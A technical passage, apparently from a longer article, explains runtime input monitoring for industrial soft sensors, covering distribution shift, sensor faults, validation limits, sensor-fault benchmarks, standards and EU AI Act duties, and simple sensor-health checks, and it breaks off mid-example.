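# Runtime monitoring of machine-learning inputs for distribution shift and noise in industrial time series

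## What an input monitor does and what can go wrong with sensor data

Runtime monitoring of a machine-learning model's inputs means checking, while the model is in service, whether the data it receives still resemble the data on which engineers tested it. In industry these data are mostly time series, such as temperatures, pressures, flows or vibration levels that instruments report at regular intervals. Many of the models are soft sensors, which use easy-to-read sensors to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) describes soft sensing as using computation and domain knowledge to estimate key process variables or product quality from available measurements. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, give the example of a mineral thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of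 a slurry. A soft sensor there estimates the concentration of the material leaving the bottom. Water removal and safe storage of the waste both depend on this concentration.

Before such a model goes into service, engineers test it under a particular set of operating states, noise levels and sensor faults. Its validated conditions are the ones under which it met its performance requirement, and the reference data are recordings that represent those conditions. An input monitor is software that runs alongside the deployed model and checks incoming data against the validated conditions. It does not need information about whether the model's outputs are right.

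### Why a validated model can fail silently

Conventional software often stops with an error when it receives something it cannot process, but a soft sensor turns almost any row of numbers of the right length into an estimate, and a bad estimate looks much like a good one. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observed that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently" and that the software around them rarely checked incoming data for signs of change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, describes a similar problem, in which systems stay available and return technically valid answers while their predictions get worse. Errors in data preparation can also pass unnoticed into a sound model.

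A plant can seldom check a soft sensor's estimates against the true values in time, because it installed the sensor to estimate a quantity that nobody measures continuously. Zong and colleagues point out that these estimates can diverge from the real process after sensor drift, a change of feedstock, maintenance or a new control policy, and that fresh sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may then take hours or days. Meanwhile, the biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

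Some true values never arrive. Naveed and colleagues include the case in which corrective action prevents them. For example, an operator who changes the recipe because of a bad forecast also prevents the outcome that would have tested the forecast. The main reason to monitor the inputs is that they arrive every second, whatever the laboratory is doing.

### Which changes show in the inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the data in operation and that of the reference data. Write $x$ for the model's inputs and $y$ for the quantity it estimates. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define three kinds, here with plant examples:

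- Covariate shift: $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The plant runs at a throughput that was rare during validation, but the relation between sensors and product quality still holds.
- Label shift: $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. The plant makes a viscous grade more often, and each grade produces the same sensor readings as before.
- Concept drift: $p(y \mid x)$ changes and, in the pure case, $p(x)$ does not. An impurity that no instrument measures enters the feed, and the same temperatures and flows now give a different product.

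The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) uses "virtual drift" for a change in $p(x)$ and "real drift" for a change in $p(y \mid x)$. It also separates abrupt drift, where the distribution changes at one moment, from gradual drift, where samples come from both the old and the new distribution for a while.

An input monitor can detect covariate shift. It can detect label shift only through its effect on the inputs, because $p(x) = \sum_y p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. If the share of viscous batches rises, readings typical of those batches become more frequent. But if two grades produce the same distribution of readings, the monitor can't detect a change in their relative proportions.

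An input monitor can miss concept drift altogether. If $p(x)$ has not changed, any statistic that uses only the inputs behaves as it did before, so its alarms become no more frequent. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a finance paper, proves a version of this for models that rank shares, showing that under strict concept shift no aggregate of error scores predicted from the inputs does better than chance. For changes in the inputs, the same paper cites work by Hinder and colleagues from 2020, which reduces detection without labels to a test of whether the data are statistically independent of time. Detectors that work for every such change exist under broad conditions, but this result does not establish how many minutes of data a detector will need.

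Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran the experiment on 1.37 million consumer loans. When he altered the input features, an index of how far their distribution had moved rose by as much as 1.84. A common industry threshold for the index itself is 0.2. When he altered only the relation between features and outcomes, the readings of all four of his monitors did not change at all in any time window. The set-up guaranteed this, because a calculation on unchanged inputs gives an unchanged result, so the experiment confirms the argument but adds little to it.

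*Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that label-free detectors assume that the inputs and their relation to the output often change together. This is often true in real plants, where a new feedstock may well change both, but it isn't guaranteed, so a plant with an input monitor still needs laboratory samples. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) adds that the drift may affect only one machine or one operating region. It proposes dividing a limited number of true measurements between points near large past errors and regions that have gone unchecked for a long time.

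Inputs can also change without doing any harm. Solozobov cites Eck and colleagues (2022), who applied a standard two-sample test to the data of deployed supply-chain models. Every test was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to operations. An alarm from an input monitor therefore means that the validation results may no longer apply, though the estimate may still be fine.

### What a reading is made of

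To say what has changed, it helps to take a sensor reading apart. At time $t$,

$$r_t = D(q_t + b_t + e_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reading, $q_t$ the true quantity, $b_t$ the bias of the instrument and $e_t$ its random noise. The standard deviation of $e_t$ is the noise level. $D$ is the data path, meaning everything between the sensing element and the model: conversion to digital form, clipping at the limits of the range, change of units, transmission, time-stamping, storage.

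A process change alters $q_t$, as when the reactor gets hotter and the instrument correctly reports it. An instrument fault alters $b_t$ or $e_t$ while the process continues as before. Data-path corruption alters $D$. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that assumes Celsius where the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Such a mix-up can cause a correct measurement of 80 °C to reach the model as 176.

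*Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Jombo, Zhang and Lu, 2024) briefly defines nine sensor faults. The table below includes six of them and adds dropout, which is not among the nine.

| Fault | What happens to the readings | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | They sit a constant distance from the true value | $b_t$ takes a fixed, non-zero value |
| Drift | They move away from the original calibration little by little | $b_t$ grows with time |
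| Noise growth | They scatter more widely around the true value, for example because of poor grounding or electromagnetic interference | the noise level rises |
| Stuck value | They repeat one number whatever the process does | $r_t$ no longer depends on $q_t$ |
| Spike | One reading, or a very few, jump far from their neighbours | $e_t$ is briefly very large |
| Saturation | They stop at the end of the range while the true value goes beyond it | $D$ clips |
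| Dropout | They fail to arrive, or a placeholder such as zero takes their place | $D$ loses data |

The remaining three in Jombo and colleagues' list are crosstalk (the sensor responds to something it is not meant to measure), hysteresis (the reading depends on whether the quantity is rising or falling) and hard-over (the output jumps above its maximum threshold). Drift in the table is a property of an instrument and differs from concept drift, although one can cause the other.

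Hodge and colleagues count sensor faults among the causes of covariate shift, but these faults do not quite fit their definition because they can also change $p(y \mid x)$. Suppose a thermometer starts to read 1 °C too high. A reading of 81 °C now comes from a reactor at 80 °C, so the product quality associated with that reading changes, and $p(y \mid x)$ changes along with $p(x)$. The input monitor detects only the change in $p(x)$, and that change can disappear. If a controller uses the same thermometer to hold the reactor at its set-point, it will cool the reactor until the readings look normal again. The reactor then runs 1 °C too cold, and only other signals, such as the coolant flow or a second thermometer, can reveal the fault.

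The causes are therefore harder to separate in real readings than in the equation, and no statistic of a single channel can distinguish some of them. Jombo and colleagues call separating sensor faults from genuine machine faults the most significant challenge in their field, and suggest using redundant sensors and contextual information. Zong and colleagues use contextual information to distinguish five causes: a fixed offset, a proportional distortion, a hidden change of load, a change in how fast the process responds, and a change in the relation to the output. They use a language model to infer the likely cause from shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals, so the method depends on usable records.

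### Operating domain, distance from the training data, model behaviour

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts runtime monitors by what they examine. An operational-design-domain monitor checks stated rules about the operating conditions. In a plant, these rules might require that the product grade is on the approved list, the throughput is within its tested range and every required instrument is in service. An out-of-distribution monitor measures how far the incoming data are from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's behaviour for signs of error, including its internal values, its confidence and the consistency of its outputs.

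An input monitor performs the functions of both the operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors, but it measures an input's distance from the reference data from validation. These data may cover a wider or narrower range than the training data.

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each type on a small neural network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. Each monitor alone caught roughly a fifth of the errors. All three together caught nearly half, but they also rejected correctly handled images equal to 31% of the whole set.

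Then they corrupted the images in several ways, including with random noise. At the mildest of three noise levels, the network erred on 31.9% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor, which compared simple properties such as brightness and edge content with their range in the training data, rejected all of these images. It also rejected practically all the images that the network still got right, another 67.9% of the total. The model-behaviour monitor missed most failures. At the strongest noise level, the network failed on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor caught failures on only 4.7%. The test used still images and one simple monitor of each type, so the numbers do not carry over to a reactor. But the noise was obvious in the inputs and nearly absent from the internal values that the model-behaviour monitor checked, and a threshold taken from the training data alone bore little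 relation to how much noise the network could tolerate.

### False alarms, missed detections and delay

A detector is a statistic with a threshold. Three measures describe how well a monitor built on detectors works. The false-alarm rate is the number of alarms per hour while the data still meet the validated conditions. The missed-detection rate is the share of departures from those conditions that end without an alarm. Detection delay is the time from the start of a departure to the alarm.

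The false-alarm rate for sensor data has to be stated per hour, because a small percentage can still mean many alarms. A detector that checks one reading a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If one normal reading in a thousand crosses its threshold, operators get 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about 86 a day. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more small departures from normal. The engineer can instead compute the statistic over a longer window of recent readings, which makes it steadier but usually delays detection.

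Dario and colleagues use related measures, with two differences. First, they count a miss when the network makes an error and the monitor accepts the image. An input monitor is instead judged against the validated conditions, so noise above the limit counts as a departure even if the soft sensor's estimate is still accurate. Second, they judge each image separately, so their measures don't include delay. Delay matters in a plant because a correct alarm may arrive after the bad estimate has already moved a valve.

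Few published monitors have such figures from live operation. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production.

### The running example

A controller holds a reactor's temperature at its set-point. An instrument reads the temperature once a second, and the readings feed a soft sensor that estimates product quality. The instrument's noise level is 0.1 °C. During validation, the soft sensor met its performance requirement at noise levels up to 0.2 °C, so the instrument's noise could double and still be within the validated range.

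In the troublesome case, the noise level jumps to 0.4 °C for 5 consecutive readings in every 100 and returns to 0.1 °C for the other 95, rather than rising steadily. Noise that rises in short bursts separated by quiet periods is called intermittent noise, and the fraction of readings that fall inside a burst is the duty cycle, here 5%. A loose connector could cause this pattern, as could a motor that starts and stops near the signal cable. The pattern is neither abrupt nor gradual drift, because the readings keep alternating between two distributions and never settle in the new one. The soft sensor works with twice the noise it has been validated for, for five seconds at a time, 36 times an hour, while every long-run average of the readings can look normal.

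## Setting the limits from validation results

An input monitor needs a limit for everything the validation covered, like the reactor's limit of 0.2 °C of noise. Software must be able to check each limit against incoming readings. The table below lists such limits for the reactor, based on an invented validation report.

| What the engineers tested | What the monitor can check |
|---|---|
| Set-points from 70 to 90 °C | Set-point between 70 and 90 °C, readings within 1 °C of it |
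| Grades A and B in steady production | Grade code is A or B, plant mode is "production" |
| Constant noise up to 0.2 °C | Noise level estimated from recent readings stays below a limit somewhat under 0.2 °C |
| A frozen thermometer for up to 30 seconds | No more than 30 identical readings in a row |
| Missing readings for up to 10 seconds | No gap longer than 10 readings |
| Thermometer bias: not tested | No tolerance; any sign of bias is outside the validated conditions |

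The limit for each tolerated fault needs to specify a duration as well as a size. A model that uses the last minute of readings may cope with ten seconds of missing data but fail when ten minutes are missing. Each operating mode also needs its own limits, because a monitor with only steady-state limits would either raise an alarm at every start-up or accept estimates that nobody had tested.

The limits can only be as good as the test data. Readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so if engineers split a recording at random, the test set nearly duplicates the training set and the model looks better than it is. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko et al., 2025) recommends splitting by time or by batch and discarding a stretch of data between the parts.

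### Separate ranges and joint densities

The card lets engineers define the operating range either by setting an acceptable range for each sensor by hand or by fitting a kernel density estimate, which approximates the joint distribution of data from several sensors.

Ranges are easy to read and justify, and an alarm immediately identifies the sensor responsible. But they miss new combinations of values that are each in range. Suppose the feed rate varied between 2 and 6 m³/h during validation and the coolant flow between 10 and 30 m³/h. Because more feed releases more heat, the coolant flow stayed within 2 m³/h of five times the feed rate. If the feed rate is later 6 m³/h and the coolant flow 10 m³/h, both readings are in range, but the validation data never showed a coolant flow below 28 m³/h at that feed rate. The reaction may have stalled or the flow meter may be wrong, and in either case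 nobody has tested the soft sensor under these conditions.

A kernel density estimate places a narrow bump on each row of reference data and averages the bumps:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the reference rows, $K$ is usually a Gaussian curve and $h$ is its width. Scale both flows so that their ranges run from 0 to 1, and take $h = 0.05$. The new point then lies about 0.64 from the nearest reference row, or nearly 13 widths, and the estimated density there is practically zero. The engineer chooses a density below which the monitor treats a reading as new, for example the value that 99.9% of held-out validation rows exceed.

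A joint density needs a lot of data. If each sensor's range is divided into ten bands, two sensors have 100 combinations of bands and six have a million. Most of these will be empty even in a long recording, and the density estimate cannot distinguish combinations that are impossible or dangerous from those that are just rare. It also gives low values to states that engineers validated but the plant rarely visits. A sensible compromise is to keep a range for every sensor and add joint densities only for small groups of physically related sensors, with a separate density for each operating mode. Engineers can also limit the statistical distance between recent and reference data.

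A monitor needs the density to form a boundary around the reference data, because a model can perform badly even in regions with plenty of training data. The card instead describes the density as a boundary around the training data.

### Reading a limit off a severity–error curve

Engineers can read ranges directly from the recordings, but a healthy plant rarely records much faulty data. They therefore add an artificial fault to recordings with known true values, run the model and measure its error. They repeat this at increasing severity and plot the error against severity. The validated conditions for that fault end at the severity where the error reaches the allowed maximum.

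The numbers below are invented. Let the soft sensor's root-mean-square error be allowed to reach 1.0 percentage point of product purity. Without any sensor noise its error would be 0.6, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ (in °C) raises it to

$$E(\sigma) = \sqrt{0.6^2 + (4\sigma)^2}.$$

The thermometer's noise already has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The variances of independent noise sources add, so to reach a total standard deviation of $\sigma$, the engineers must add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2 - 0.1^2}$.

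| Total noise level (°C) | Noise to add (°C) | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 0.112 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.173 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.229 | 1.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.283 | 1.34 |
| 0.40 | 0.387 | 1.71 |

The curve reaches the allowed maximum at 0.2 °C. An engineer who forgot the thermometer's own noise and added 0.2 °C of noise would be testing at 0.224 °C, and would reject a noise level that the model can handle.

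The monitor's limit has to be lower than 0.2 °C because the monitor only estimates the noise level. With 100 independent Gaussian readings, the estimate has a standard error of about 7%. If the true noise level and the limit were both 0.2 °C, roughly half of all windows would raise no alarm. With a limit of 0.17 °C, about 98 windows in 100 would raise one. Normal noise of 0.1 °C is far below this limit, so it should rarely trigger alarms. However, the monitor will also raise alarms between 0.17 and 0.2 °C, where the soft sensor still met its requirement. The test error is also uncertain, so a short test recording needs a wider margin.

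This curve describes constant noise, and so it leaves out what happens when noise comes in bursts.

In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) ran this type of test on their algorithm for classifying data from reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. The algorithm sorts time series of spin rate and friction into normal behaviour and four kinds of anomaly, each with three levels of urgency. They disturbed correctly classified series with three kinds of random noise, a slow trend, missing data and a change of amplitude, increasing the strength step by step to find where the classification became unstable.

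Tolerance differed greatly between faults. Amplitude changes above 2% strongly affected the result, while removing up to half of the data did not radically change it for most classes. At similar signal-to-noise ratios, the networks performed much better with uniform noise than with Gaussian or Poisson noise. A noise level in a validation report is therefore incomplete without the distribution of the injected noise.

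The limit also depends on what counts as a failure. When Longuet and colleagues ignored the urgency level and checked only whether the networks detected the anomaly, the same networks were quite robust to amplitude changes. A plant that uses a soft sensor to sort batches into "good" and "bad" may likewise tolerate more noise than one that feeds the exact estimate to a controller.

### SensorFault-Bench

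Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, built a public set of stress tests called SensorFault-Bench. It tests forecasting models, which predict future values from past readings, and corrupts only the input, so that any rise in error comes from the fault. All models receive 96 hourly readings per channel. The four datasets are:

- air quality at a Beijing station (12 channels, forecasting fine-particle pollution 6 hours ahead);
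- a wind turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm (65 channels, forecasting power 6 hours ahead);
- an electricity transformer (7 channels, forecasting all of them 96 hours ahead);
- freeway traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area (862 channels, forecasting all of them 96 hours ahead).

Each of eight faults has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1, which sets the strength of the fault on a straight line between harmless and the strongest tested value:

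$$\theta(s) = \theta_{\min} + s\,(\theta_{\max} - \theta_{\min}).$$

Offsets, noise and spikes are measured in standard deviations of the channel's training data. Missing data affects all channels. For every other fault, higher severity also means more affected channels, up to half of those eligible.

| Fault | Readings affected, out of 96 | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift (here a constant offset) | 96 | Offset of 0.75 |
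| Attenuation | 96 | Signal shrinks to a quarter |
| Noise | 96 | Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 |
| Spike | 1 per channel | Jump of 7.5 |
| Time stretch | 48 | Signal runs at a fifth of its speed |
| Time compression | 48 | Signal runs at ten times its speed |
| Stuck sensor | Up to 95, rising with severity | One value throughout |
| Missing data | Up to 48, rising with severity | Last value fills the gap |

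Among the eight faults, noise covers the whole input window and a spike lasts one step. None of them is a noisy stretch of five or ten readings.

The benchmark reports three quantities for each model, and lower is better for all three. The first is the model's mean squared error on clean data. The second is worst-scenario degradation. To compute it, the benchmark divides the model's error under each of eight faults, averaged over all severities, by its clean error and takes the largest ratio. The third is the error under that worst fault. The results below compare seven models.

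| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Smallest degradation | Lowest error under worst fault | Chronos-2 (clean, degradation, worst fault) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | GRU, 0.281 | TSMixer, 1.153 | GRU, 0.352 | 0.349, 1.230, 0.429 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 1.064 | GRU, 0.368 | 0.401, 1.160, 0.466 |
| Transformer | PatchTST, 0.431 | GRU, 1.064 | DLinear, 0.548 | 0.496, 1.448, 0.718 |
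| Traffic | PatchTST, 0.453 | DLinear, 1.177 | ModernTCN, 0.728 | 0.602, 1.911, 1.150 |

GRU is a recurrent neural network, ModernTCN a convolutional one, PatchTST a transformer, TSMixer a stack of simple layers and DLinear a linear model. On three of the four datasets, the model with the lowest clean error did not have the lowest error under its worst fault. The best models on each measure stayed the same when the researchers retrained the models with two other random seeds. A small degradation does not by itself make a model a good choice. GRU degraded least on the transformer data, but it had the highest clean error of all seven models.

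Chronos-2 is a large pretrained forecasting model that the researchers used without training it on the four datasets. Its clean error was about the same as that of repeating the last value on the Beijing data (0.349 against 0.353) and worse on the wind turbine data (0.401 against 0.389). It had the largest degradation of all on the transformer and traffic data. Its error on the traffic data nearly doubled, although its clean error there showed no sign of a problem.

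Noise and other distortions of the values hurt most when the model forecast a single quantity, while stuck or missing readings hurt most when it forecast every channel. Windmann and colleagues then changed the transformer task to forecast only the oil temperature, 6 hours ahead, which is closer to what a soft sensor does. Under the worst fault, the errors of the six models other than the naive forecast rose to between 5.6 and 6.2 times their clean values. Noise is therefore worth testing early when validating a soft sensor.

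Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to maximise its error, reduced average degradation from faults by 0.136 on the Beijing data but increased it by 0.023 on the traffic data. A plant that retrains its model this way has to measure the severity–error curves again, because the old limits apply only to the old model.

These scores can't be used to set a monitor's limits because they average over severity and so don't show the point at which error becomes unacceptable. The severity scale is also coarse for a well-controlled process. If the reactor's temperature had a standard deviation of 5 °C across all set-points, the strongest noise setting would add 5 °C of noise, and the noise that takes the thermometer to its limit of 0.2 °C would correspond to a severity of about 0.035. The rankings also depend on the choice of severities. When the researchers gave more weight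 to mild faults, a different model had the lowest error under its worst fault on two of the four datasets. They state that the scores "cannot certify safety or determine operating limits" and suggest calibrating the severities to a specific plant's recorded faults. The software is useful for that, and the published rankings can help narrow down the candidate models beforehand.

### The Industrial AI Robustness Card

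The Industrial AI Robustness Card, from an overlapping group of researchers, is a template for writing down validation results for time-series models. It has five parts:

- general information, such as the model version, provider and place of use;
- intended use, including what the model is not for;
- data, with their origin and quality and the operating domain in which the model should perform well;
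- evaluation, with performance measures, uncertainty and stress tests;
- known limitations.

Under the accompanying protocol, engineers should preferably test on real recordings of unusual batches, machines or operating states where these exist. When the faults are artificial, they should plot error against fault severity. They should also measure how far each test scenario lies from the training data.

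Windmann and colleagues filled in a card for a soft sensor that forecasts penicillin concentration in a fermentation tank. The model is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, that uses 90 time steps to forecast the next 30. Its data come from IndPenSim, a simulation of an industrial-scale process. The stress tests include sensor noise, missing channels and injected faults. The card restricts the model to research and rules out using it to control a real process. Under limitations, it lists three conditions that the tests did not cover: long periods of fouling, rare mechanical faults and disturbances in the upstream feed. This list is as useful for a monitor as the test results, because it identifies conditions for which no tolerance exists.

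The researchers reported that most of their effort went into organising the data and scenarios, after which software could generate the card. But a plant could complete every field and still have no alarm limit to enter into its monitoring software, because the card recommends setting acceptance thresholds without supplying any and gives no rule for turning a boundary of the operating domain into an alarm. The user also has to decide which faults to test and how strong to make them.

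### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full standard and covers formal methods. These may produce a mathematical proof that a network behaves as required for all inputs within stated bounds, a counterexample, or no result.

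In their satellite study, Longuet and colleagues disturbed each time series ten times, drew bounds around the processed results and used a formal verification program called Marabou to check every possible input within those bounds. The proof holds for the small neural networks inside the algorithm, but the bounds come from samples, so a real disturbance could produce an input outside them.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is closest to the stress tests described here. ISO/IEC (2025) completed the draft in December 2025, and BSI (2026) made an identical text available in Britain in February as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3*. ISO/IEC closed the public enquiry on 28 April 2026. The draft may still change, and it carries a warning not to refer to it as an International Standard.

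The draft requires developers to set and justify their thresholds before the assessment, so they cannot change the allowed error after seeing the curve. They must evaluate each part of the operating domain against its own threshold. The reactor therefore needs a separate curve for each product grade, since an average over both could hide a failure in one.

Developers must also test disturbances singly where possible and in meaningful combinations. In the invented purity example, noise of 0.2 °C raises the error from 0.6 to 1.0, which is just acceptable. If a certain thermometer bias alone has the same effect, the two together raise the error to $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.28$. A monitor with a separate limit for each fault would accept this state, so the engineers have to tighten the limits or add a rule for joint faults.

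Once the model is in service, the draft requires its operators to collect representative data regularly and test the model against the original thresholds, to verify that the conditions of use are still compatible with the validated ones. They must do this more often where the risk is higher. This periodic test does not replace a monitor that checks every second. The draft also allows for such a monitor, since robustness can come from detecting a disturbance and handing control to an operator. In that case, the assessment can examine how well the detection works.

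### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness for which the provider tested the system, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults, through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans.

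Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after the sale, following a written plan. Under Article 26, the company using the system must monitor its operation according to the instructions. A plant that builds its own soft sensor may have both sets of duties. None of these articles expressly requires an input monitor or sets a noise level or error limit, so these values still have to come from validation.

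The duties may apply to fewer soft sensors than the robustness card suggests. In the card paper, Windmann and colleagues write that soft sensors informing manufacturing decisions, batch release or dosing will "very likely" be high-risk under Article 6 and Annex III. The Act, as adopted in 2024, does not support this as a general claim. The eight areas in Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Drug manufacturing is not among them. The infrastructure entry includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so a soft sensor that triggers an emergency shutdown at a waterworks could be high-risk.

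Article 6 also classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under the laws in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I includes the laws on pressure equipment and medical devices but not the one on medicines, so a soft sensor that only estimates penicillin concentration is probably not high-risk, while one that protects a pressurised reactor might be. The good manufacturing practice rules for medicines, which the card paper also cites, apply to the penicillin plant in either case.

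The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products under Annex I, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

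## Checking single readings and sensor health

Simple rules can find some sensor problems from one reading or a short run of readings, before any comparison with reference data. IOOS (2020), the United States' network for ocean measurements, lists 13 such rules for temperature and salinity sensors in the order they should be applied. The first rules check whether a reading arrived on time and whether the message is intact, because a corrupted message can make the later tests irrelevant. Range checks follow, then checks for spikes, fast changes and repeated values. In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) combines similar rules with change detectors for industrial data and tests the whole set on thousands of artificial faults.

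These checks have to run on the raw readings, because smoothing hides signs of a fault. If a faulty link sends a single zero among readings of 80 °C, a ten-reading average drops to 72 °C, which is a plausible temperature for the reactor. Filling gaps can also hide problems. Windmann and colleagues point out that when software repeats the last value across a gap, the model receives the same flat segment that a stuck sensor would produce, with nothing to mark the data as missing.

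### Missing, late and impossible values

A monitor finds late data by comparing the newest time stamp with the current time. On the reactor, the limit is the ten-reading gap from validation. The time stamp should come from the instrument, since a delayed reading looks recent if the receiving computer stamps it on arrival.

*A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric for Near-Real-Time, Cloud-Replicated Closed-Loop Manufacturing Process Control* (2026) describes a platform that checks incoming data on production lines such as plastic extrusion. Each data source sends a "heartbeat" message every second or two, and every reading carries its original time stamp and a quality mark. The software does not act on values that are too old. If the heartbeat stops or too many values are missing, the software disengages and the machine's own controller returns to its built-in safe behaviour.

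IOOS range checks separate values that the instrument cannot produce from values that are merely unexpected. If the reactor's thermometer can report 0 to 150 °C, a reading of −40 °C must be an error. A reading of 110 °C is outside the validated conditions but may be correct, so an operator needs to know about it. Engineers should also list the placeholders that their software uses for missing data, such as −999. Zero is a poor placeholder for a flow meter because the meter correctly reads zero when the pump stops.

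### Stuck, replayed and saturated readings

Random noise makes exact repetition rare, so Klymenko's software looks for it directly.

| Fault | Rule |
|---|---|
| Stuck value | Six identical readings in a row |
| Replayed segment, where the data path sends old readings again | Four readings in a row that each exactly equal a reading from the previous 256 |
| Saturation | A reading equals the highest or lowest of the last 16 and occurs three times in the last 64 |

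The monitor can record a stuck value after six readings and alert the operator only if the fault lasts, because the soft sensor tolerated a frozen thermometer for 30 seconds during validation. Saturation does not always indicate a fault, since some sensors reach the end of their range in normal use. *Data Quality Audit and Bivariate Temperature-Humidity Analysis of a Long-Term LoRaWAN Network* (2026) gives the example of a humidity sensor at 100% in heavy rain.

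Exact-value checks stop working on signals quantised in coarse steps. For example, a check might raise an alarm when a thermometer gives six identical readings in a row. In a steady reactor, a thermometer with a noise level of 0.1 °C that reports in steps of 0.01 °C would trigger a false alarm about once in nine months. With steps of 0.1 °C, it would trigger about eight an hour.

The replay check fails even sooner, because a few hundred steady readings in steps of 0.01 °C contain only a few dozen different values, and nearly every reading matches an earlier one. Klymenko's software treats a channel as quantised if more than 20% of successive differences are zero or more than 5% of readings repeat an earlier value. It then turns off all the exact-value checks. This is stricter than necessary, because the thermometer with steps of 0.01 °C would also lose its stuck-value check, which works well.

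A plant with coarse sensors can wait for longer runs instead. Thirty identical readings in a row would practically never occur by chance on the reactor, even with steps of 0.1 °C. NOAA's 2016 edition of the ocean manual includes the option of setting a minimum standard deviation or range over a set period, which also finds sensors whose output is almost flat. The LoRaWAN audit identifies repeated messages by matching the device's identifier and message counter, so its check doesn't depend on step size.

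### Outliers and the Hampel filter

A single reading of 82 °C between two readings of 80 °C passes every check so far. The IOOS spike test compares each reading with the average of its two neighbours, which works for one bad value but has difficulty with two or three in a row. The Hampel filter uses a running median instead. In the standard version, which *How to spot outliers* (2026) sets out, a reading $r_t$ is an outlier if

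$$\frac{|r_t - m_t|}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t} > k,$$

where $m_t$ is the median of a window centred on $r_t$ and $k$ is the threshold. $\mathrm{MAD}_t$, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the window's readings from $m_t$. The factor 1.4826 converts it into a standard deviation if the noise is Gaussian. In a window of 11 readings, up to five can be wildly wrong and the median will still lie among the good ones.

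For live use, Klymenko replaces the centred window of 11, which needs five future readings, with the last 11 readings. The software also divides by a noise level estimated beforehand rather than the MAD, because the MAD of 11 readings was so imprecise that outliers of five to six times the noise level went undetected on development data. On quantised signals, the MAD is also zero if six of the 11 readings are identical, and any different reading then counts as an outlier. Klymenko's threshold is at least 4.5 times the noise level, or 0.45 °C for the reactor's thermometer.

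The filter also treats the first few readings after a real change as outliers. If the true temperature jumps by 1 °C, the median stays at the old level until six of the 11 readings come from the new one. Software that deletes outliers without recording them would lose the start of the event. Klymenko's software passes the median on to later detectors but keeps a record of each rejected reading.

### Estimating the noise level

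The ordinary standard deviation of recent readings is a poor measure of noise because it also includes movement of the process. Klymenko estimates the noise level from the differences between successive readings:

$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\operatorname{median}_t |r_t - r_{t-1}|}{0.6745\,\sqrt{2}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ arises because each difference contains two independent errors. Their variances add to $2\sigma^2$, so the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The factor 0.6745 converts a median into a standard deviation. Half of all values from a Gaussian distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, so the median size of the differences is $0.6745\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $0.954\,\sigma$.

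Take ten readings from the reactor, in °C:

80.05, 80.14, 80.02, 79.95, 79.84, 79.98, 79.90, 80.08, 80.03, 80.13

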